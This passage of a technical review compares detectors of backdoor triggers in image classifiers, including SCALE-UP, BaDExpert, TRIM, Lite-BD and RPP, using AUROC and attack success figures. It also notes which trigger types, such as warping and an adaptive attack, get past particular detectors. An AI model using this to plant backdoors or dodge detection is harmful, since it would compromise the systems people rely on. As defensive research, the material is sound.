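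SCALE-UP, the method of Guo and colleagues, brightens the picture instead. The program multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, caps the results at the maximum value, and runs each copy through the model. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label:

SPC(x) = (1/5) · Σ 1[C(n·x) = C(x)], summed over n = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

SPC stands for scaled prediction consistency. C(x) is the model's label for picture x, and the bracket equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. Two invented pictures show how SPC works.

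| Picture | Original label | ×3 | ×5 | ×7 | ×9 | ×11 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, no trigger | cat | cat | cat | dog | frog | frog | 0.4 |
| Frog with a trigger | ship | ship | ship | ship | ship | bird | 0.8 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the defender would accept the first picture and flag the second.

Multiplying pixel values by 3 makes every pixel above a third of the maximum fully bright, and multiplying by 11 does the same to every pixel above an eleventh. This washes out most of an ordinary photograph, so its predicted label tends to change. Guo and colleagues found that labels forced by a trigger were much more stable. They also proved this for a simplified model, but only as the number of poisoned training pictures approaches the number of clean ones. Real attackers poison far fewer, so the proof supports the idea but doesn't guarantee that it works in practice.

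SCALE-UP does not require the trigger to be a patch. Brightening a warped picture gives the same result as warping a brightened one until pixels reach their maximum value, so the warp partly survives. In Guo and colleagues' main tests, SCALE-UP had an AUROC of 0.918 for WaNet on CIFAR-10 and 0.943 on Tiny ImageNet, and 0.945 and 0.948 for ISSBA. It needs only the model's predicted labels and no clean pictures, although a second version uses 100 clean pictures per class to correct for classes whose labels are naturally stable.

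The results depend heavily on the choice of brightening. When Guo and colleagues added random noise instead, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.497 for WaNet and 0.421 for ISSBA. Instead of guessing the trigger, a defender who uses this kind of method has to guess which change the trigger will survive and ordinary content will not.

### Making a copy that remembers only the backdoor

BaDExpert, developed by Xie and colleagues, changes the model instead of the picture. It works as follows:

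1. The defender copies the suspect model and trains the copy briefly on 2,000 clean pictures with deliberately wrong labels. Each class takes the label of the next one. The copy forgets much of what it knew about ordinary pictures but still responds to the trigger. Xie and colleagues call it the backdoor expert.
2. The defender trains a second copy on the same pictures with the correct labels, at a much higher learning rate. This repaired copy still recognises ordinary pictures but loses much of its response to the trigger.
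3. For each new input x, the original model predicts a class, y.
4. The program divides the repaired copy's confidence in y by the expert's confidence in y, and flags the input if the result is low.

Suppose the original model labels a triggered picture "dog". The expert gives "dog" a confidence of 0.95 and the repaired copy gives it 0.05, so the score is about 0.05. For a clean picture of a cat, the expert might give "cat" 0.1 and the repaired copy 0.9, for a score of 9.

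The first step works because the copied model unlearns its normal task faster than it unlearns the backdoor. This is probably because the wrong labels contradict what it learned about cats and dogs, but none of the 2,000 pictures contains the trigger, so they don't directly contradict the backdoor. The learning rate has to be low. At 0.0001, accuracy on clean pictures fell by about 50 percentage points and the attack success rate barely changed. At 0.001, the copied model could lose both its normal accuracy and the backdoor.

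If the two copies' confidences were accurate probabilities, the score would be the kind of likelihood ratio that is optimal under the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The confidences are not accurate, so Xie and colleagues adjusted the formula to fit where clean and triggered pictures fell on a plot of the two confidences. They plotted WaNet as their example, so BaDExpert's excellent result on WaNet is not a fully independent test.

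### Results on the same twelve attacks

Xie and colleagues compared the detectors on twelve CIFAR-10 attacks that none of the detectors had been trained on. The table gives the AUROC for seven of these attacks and the average over all twelve.

| Attack | STRIP | SCALE-UP | BaDExpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.991 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Hello Kitty blend | 0.471 | 0.809 | 0.992 |
| SIG (stripes) | 0.403 | 0.696 | 0.998 |
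| Dynamic | 0.852 | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| ISSBA | 0.681 | 0.716 | 0.961 |
| WaNet (warping) | 0.498 | 0.663 | 0.997 |
| BPP (colour quantisation) | 0.501 | 0.879 | 1.000 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.702 | 0.835 | 0.990 |

The frequency detector averaged 0.731, but the noisy copies in the test set probably capped its scores at about 0.75. BaDExpert scored almost perfectly on the same test set, so it evidently did not flag random noise as an attack. This is good evidence that a detector with access to the model can avoid one of the frequency detector's main weaknesses.

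The attack success rates after filtering are closer. They averaged 5.1% with BaDExpert and 13.0% with the frequency detector. The frequency detector let fewer attacks through in eight of the twelve cases and tied in one, but did worse mainly on warping and stripes. The comparison somewhat favours it, because it also rejected about three times as many clean pictures. BaDExpert's worst result was for the Dynamic attack, which still succeeded 16.3% of the time.

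A defender who is worried about one kind of trigger might therefore do better with the frequency detector, but an attacker who can choose the trigger will pick warping. BaDExpert is much stronger against that attacker because it had no comparable failure.

It needs enough clean pictures. Against the Hello Kitty blend, its AUROC was 0.992 with 2,000 clean pictures, 0.951 with 400, 0.912 with 200 and 0.729 with 100. With 100 pictures, SCALE-UP did better, at 0.798.

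Xie and colleagues also tested BaDExpert on attacks that challenge its main assumption, that the backdoor can be separated from the model's normal abilities. Its AUROC was 0.955 when the trigger made the model assign inputs from every class to a neighbouring class, and 0.923 for "natural" backdoors, patterns that a model has learned by accident from clean data. An attack they tailored to BaDExpert reduced the AUROC to 0.870. That attack succeeded on only 73.5% of triggered inputs before any filtering, so evading the detector made the attack somewhat less reliable.

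### Fixing the false alarm rate in advance

A defender can also choose an acceptable false alarm rate first and set the threshold to match. Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, published a way to do this in 2023. The defender scores n clean pictures, picks a maximum false alarm rate α, and sets the threshold so that the share of clean scores at or below it is

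1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

The false alarm rate on future clean pictures is then at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ. The square root is a safety margin in case the n pictures were unrepresentative by chance.

With 1,000 clean pictures and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 4.3 percentage points. To guarantee that at most 5% of clean pictures are flagged, the defender must set the threshold high enough to flag only about 7 of the 1,000. A 1% guarantee would take more than 18,000 clean pictures. The formula is cautious because it covers every threshold at once. A defender could get the same 1% guarantee by scoring 299 clean pictures and using the highest score as the threshold. The chance that none of the 299 falls in the top 1% of clean scores is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%.

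The guarantee holds for almost any score, including the frequency detector's. It assumes that future clean pictures come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold, so a new camera would invalidate it. It covers only false alarms because, as Xian and colleagues point out, guaranteeing a detection rate would require assumptions about the triggered pictures.

The score uses the victim network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before its final decision. It measures how far a picture's features lie from the average of the clean pictures, allowing for how much clean features vary in each direction. This is a form of one-class training. Over ten attacks, the AUROC averaged 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on German traffic signs. For WaNet, it was 0.93 and 0.99. The two lowest AUROCs, both on traffic signs, were 0.76 for SIG and 0.71 for TaCT, an attack whose trigger works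 only on pictures from certain classes.

### When other researchers ran the tests

A detector's results can depend a lot on who tests it, as they do for SCALE-UP. The table compares SCALE-UP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 for the attacks that both studies included.

| Attack | Guo and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.971 | 0.964 |
| Label-consistent | 0.947 | 0.963 |
| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.716 |
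| WaNet | 0.918 | 0.663 |

The two patch attacks gave nearly the same results in both studies. SCALE-UP lost about a quarter of a point on the other two attacks, which had set it apart from older methods.

Misuse of the method is an unlikely explanation, since the two studies share a co-author, but their backdoored models differed. Guo and colleagues poisoned 5% to 10% of the training pictures and, for all but one attack, did not randomly flip or crop pictures during training. Xie and colleagues used both flips and crops, and poisoned 2% of the pictures for ISSBA and 5% for WaNet. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that SCALE-UP needs a network that has overfitted the trigger, and their training conditions encourage overfitting. Retraining their WaNet model with flips and crops would be a simple way to check whether overfitting explains the difference in results.

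They also warned that SCALE-UP may fail on simple tasks such as traffic signs and handwritten digits. Later tests confirmed it:

- On traffic signs, Xie and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.627 for SCALE-UP, below both the frequency detector (0.724) and STRIP (0.790). Its score for WaNet was 0.341, so it ranked most warped signs as safer than clean ones.
- Also on traffic signs, Xian and colleagues measured 0.86 for BadNets and 0.72 for ISSBA, but only 0.55 and 0.51 for two attacks designed to make poisoned pictures resemble clean ones inside the network.
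- On handwritten digits, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, made some classes much rarer than others. SCALE-UP falsely flagged 17.5% of clean pictures when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, 56.8% when it was ten times the size, and 84.3% at a hundred times. It caught nearly all the poisoned pictures in these three tests, but at a ratio of 200 it flagged almost nothing.

SCALE-UP also raised many false alarms on balanced data. In Xie and colleagues' tests, it rejected about 18% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 37% of the traffic signs that an unattacked model would have classified correctly.

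BaDExpert's average of 0.990 deserves some caution because it comes from the detector's own developers. SCALE-UP likewise had a self-reported average of 0.928 on CIFAR-10 before others tested it.

### Three methods from 2026

TRIM, which *Beyond Small Patches* introduced in September 2026, looks for the part of the picture that controls the label. It divides the picture into regions, paints over one region at a time with plausible content, and queries the model after each change. If the label changes, TRIM treats that region as a possible trigger. It then repaints all such regions together and classifies the result. It needs neither clean pictures nor access to the model's weights.

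On CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average attack success rate from 97.94% to 3.77%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from 91.89% to 85.83%. On ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, the average attack success rate fell from 78.45% to 5.06%. The ImageNet-10 average includes a Dynamic attack that succeeded only 10.46% of the time without a defence, about the rate expected by chance. Excluding that attack, the average fell from about 95% to 5%. TRIM did worst on input-aware triggers, which still succeeded 16.34% of the time.

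TRIM assumes that a trigger occupies a region of the picture, although its developers write that it makes no assumptions about a trigger's type, shape or location. It skips any region larger than a quarter of the picture, to avoid painting over the main object. A warp or a change of colour levels affects the whole picture, so it leaves no separate region to repaint. The tests included a "Blended" attack but not WaNet, ISSBA, SIG or BPP. The main results are for 3×3-pixel triggers, so the "Blended" trigger may have been a semi-transparent patch instead of a picture-wide blend.

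*Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, February 2026) also repairs pictures and needs only the model's labels. It shrinks the picture and uses a separate neural network to enlarge it again, which tends to restore ordinary content but not a trigger. If the label doesn't change, it removes one band of frequencies at a time, and treats the picture as clean if no removal changes the label.

The second stage matters for triggers spread across the picture. After shrinking and enlarging alone, SIG still succeeded 95.3% of the time, and the smooth trigger from Zeng and colleagues 94.4%. With both stages, the rates fell to 22.6% and 11.1%. Averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the better version of Lite-BD reduced the attack success rate to 7.2%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 93.3% to 88.2%. It took about 0.05 seconds per picture. TRIM can take nearly six seconds to repaint one region of a large photograph,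 although it has a much faster option.

RPP, also from February, screens a training set. Lin and colleagues first train a preliminary model on the suspect data. They then add random noise to each picture several times, record the largest change in any class's predicted probability each time, and average these changes to get a score. A picture with changes of 0.4 and 0.2 scores 0.3, while one with changes of 0.02 and 0.01 scores 0.015. The second picture is more suspicious because triggers tend to keep predictions stable. Lin and colleagues use a clean calibration set to choose the threshold and limit the false alarm rate, much as in Xian and colleagues' framework.

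Lin and colleagues tested RPP on five datasets against ten attacks, and report that it was more accurate than 12 other defences, especially when some classes were rare. They also prove that it will detect a poisoned picture under certain conditions. They assume that the preliminary model has already learned the trigger, and they exclude attacks with several triggers or several target classes. Guo and colleagues' experiment is a reason for caution, because stability under noise did not separate warped pictures from clean ones. However, their version used only labels, which carry less information than probabilities.

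### What the defender must have

The frequency detector can screen images before anyone has trained a model on them, while the other detectors need a model that has already learned the backdoor.

| Method | Access to the model | Clean pictures | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | None | A full dataset for training | The trigger leaves traces like those of the random edits |
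| STRIP | Class probabilities | About 100 | The trigger survives overlays |
| SCALE-UP | Labels | None, or 100 per class | The model has overfitted the trigger |
| BaDExpert | Weights | About 2,000 | The backdoor outlasts normal abilities during retraining |
| Xian and colleagues | Internal features | About 1,000 | Triggered pictures have unusual features |
| TRIM | Labels | None | The trigger occupies a limited region |
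| Lite-BD | Labels | None | Resizing or removing one frequency band breaks the trigger |
| RPP | Class probabilities | A calibration set | The preliminary model has learned the trigger |

The extra requirements are modest for a company that buys a finished model. It already has the model and can usually collect a few hundred or a few thousand clean pictures. It may not have access to the training data, in which case it couldn't use the frequency detector to screen the dataset.

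Someone who has downloaded a suspect dataset, by contrast, could first train a disposable model, as RPP does, and use it to find the poisoned pictures. This takes computing time, and an attack that the disposable model fails to learn could still work on a larger model trained for longer. The frequency detector takes less computing time and does not depend on how well a model has learned the trigger. The two approaches fail for different reasons, so a defender with enough clean pictures could use both, but this would produce more false alarms.

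### Did anyone test them on new kinds of trigger?

The fairest test uses a trigger family that nobody had considered when the method was fixed. STRIP predates several of the attacks, so they provide this test. In Xie and colleagues' study, it did no better than chance on WaNet (2021) and BPP (2022). The frequency detector also predates BPP, yet it stopped that attack completely. A detector that queries the model therefore does not always generalise better than one trained on random edits.

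Xie and colleagues ran a weaker version of the test on SCALE-UP. They chose several attacks that were absent from the original SCALE-UP paper, though most already existed when Guo and colleagues designed the detector. Its AUROC ranged from 0.965 for a patch attack that alters a finished model to 0.599 for one that replaces part of the network.

BaDExpert and TRIM were each tested on attacks that their own developers chose. TRIM was also tuned using attack results, because its developers set the size limit for regions by checking which value left the lowest attack success rate.

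Among the 2026 methods, Lite-BD comes closest to a proper test of generalisation. Miah and Bi chose its first stage in a pilot study that compared ten ways of altering images against five attacks: BadNets, Blend, WaNet, SIG and BPP. They tested the finished method on those five attacks and five others. The table gives the average attack success rate that remained in each group, calculated from their results for the better version of Lite-BD.

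| Dataset | Five attacks in the pilot | Five other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| German traffic signs | 20.2% | 19.7% |

Lite-BD did about as well on the other attacks as on the pilot attacks, which suggests that Miah and Bi did not overfit the first stage to the pilot. But they do not say when they settled on the second stage, which Lite-BD needs against the smooth trigger, one of the five other attacks. They could have added it after seeing that trigger get past the first stage. The averages also hide some large failures, such as LIRA still succeeding 51.5% of the time on traffic signs.

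BaDExpert would be the most informative detector to test this way, because its reported results are the best and have no obvious gap. Researchers could freeze its learning rates and scoring formula, then run it on trigger families that first appeared after 2023 and on photographs of real trigger objects.
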